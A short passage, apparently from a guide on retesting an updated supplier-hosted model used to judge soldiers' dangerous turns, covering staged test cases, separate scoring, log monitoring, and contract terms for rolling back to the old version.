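4. Stage five dangerous turns for each soldier, which gives 60 in all, and apply the original threshold.

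The tester should keep scores for the changed cases separate from the rest, because the session contains far more of them than a normal week would. With 12 people, she will notice only a large drop in prediction scores, so she should keep watching the logs for the first few weeks, especially for bad turns that crews let pass. The army should also be able to go back to the old version. If the supplier hosts the model, the contract has to guarantee this and give the army enough notice to run the retest before the supplier withdraws the old version.
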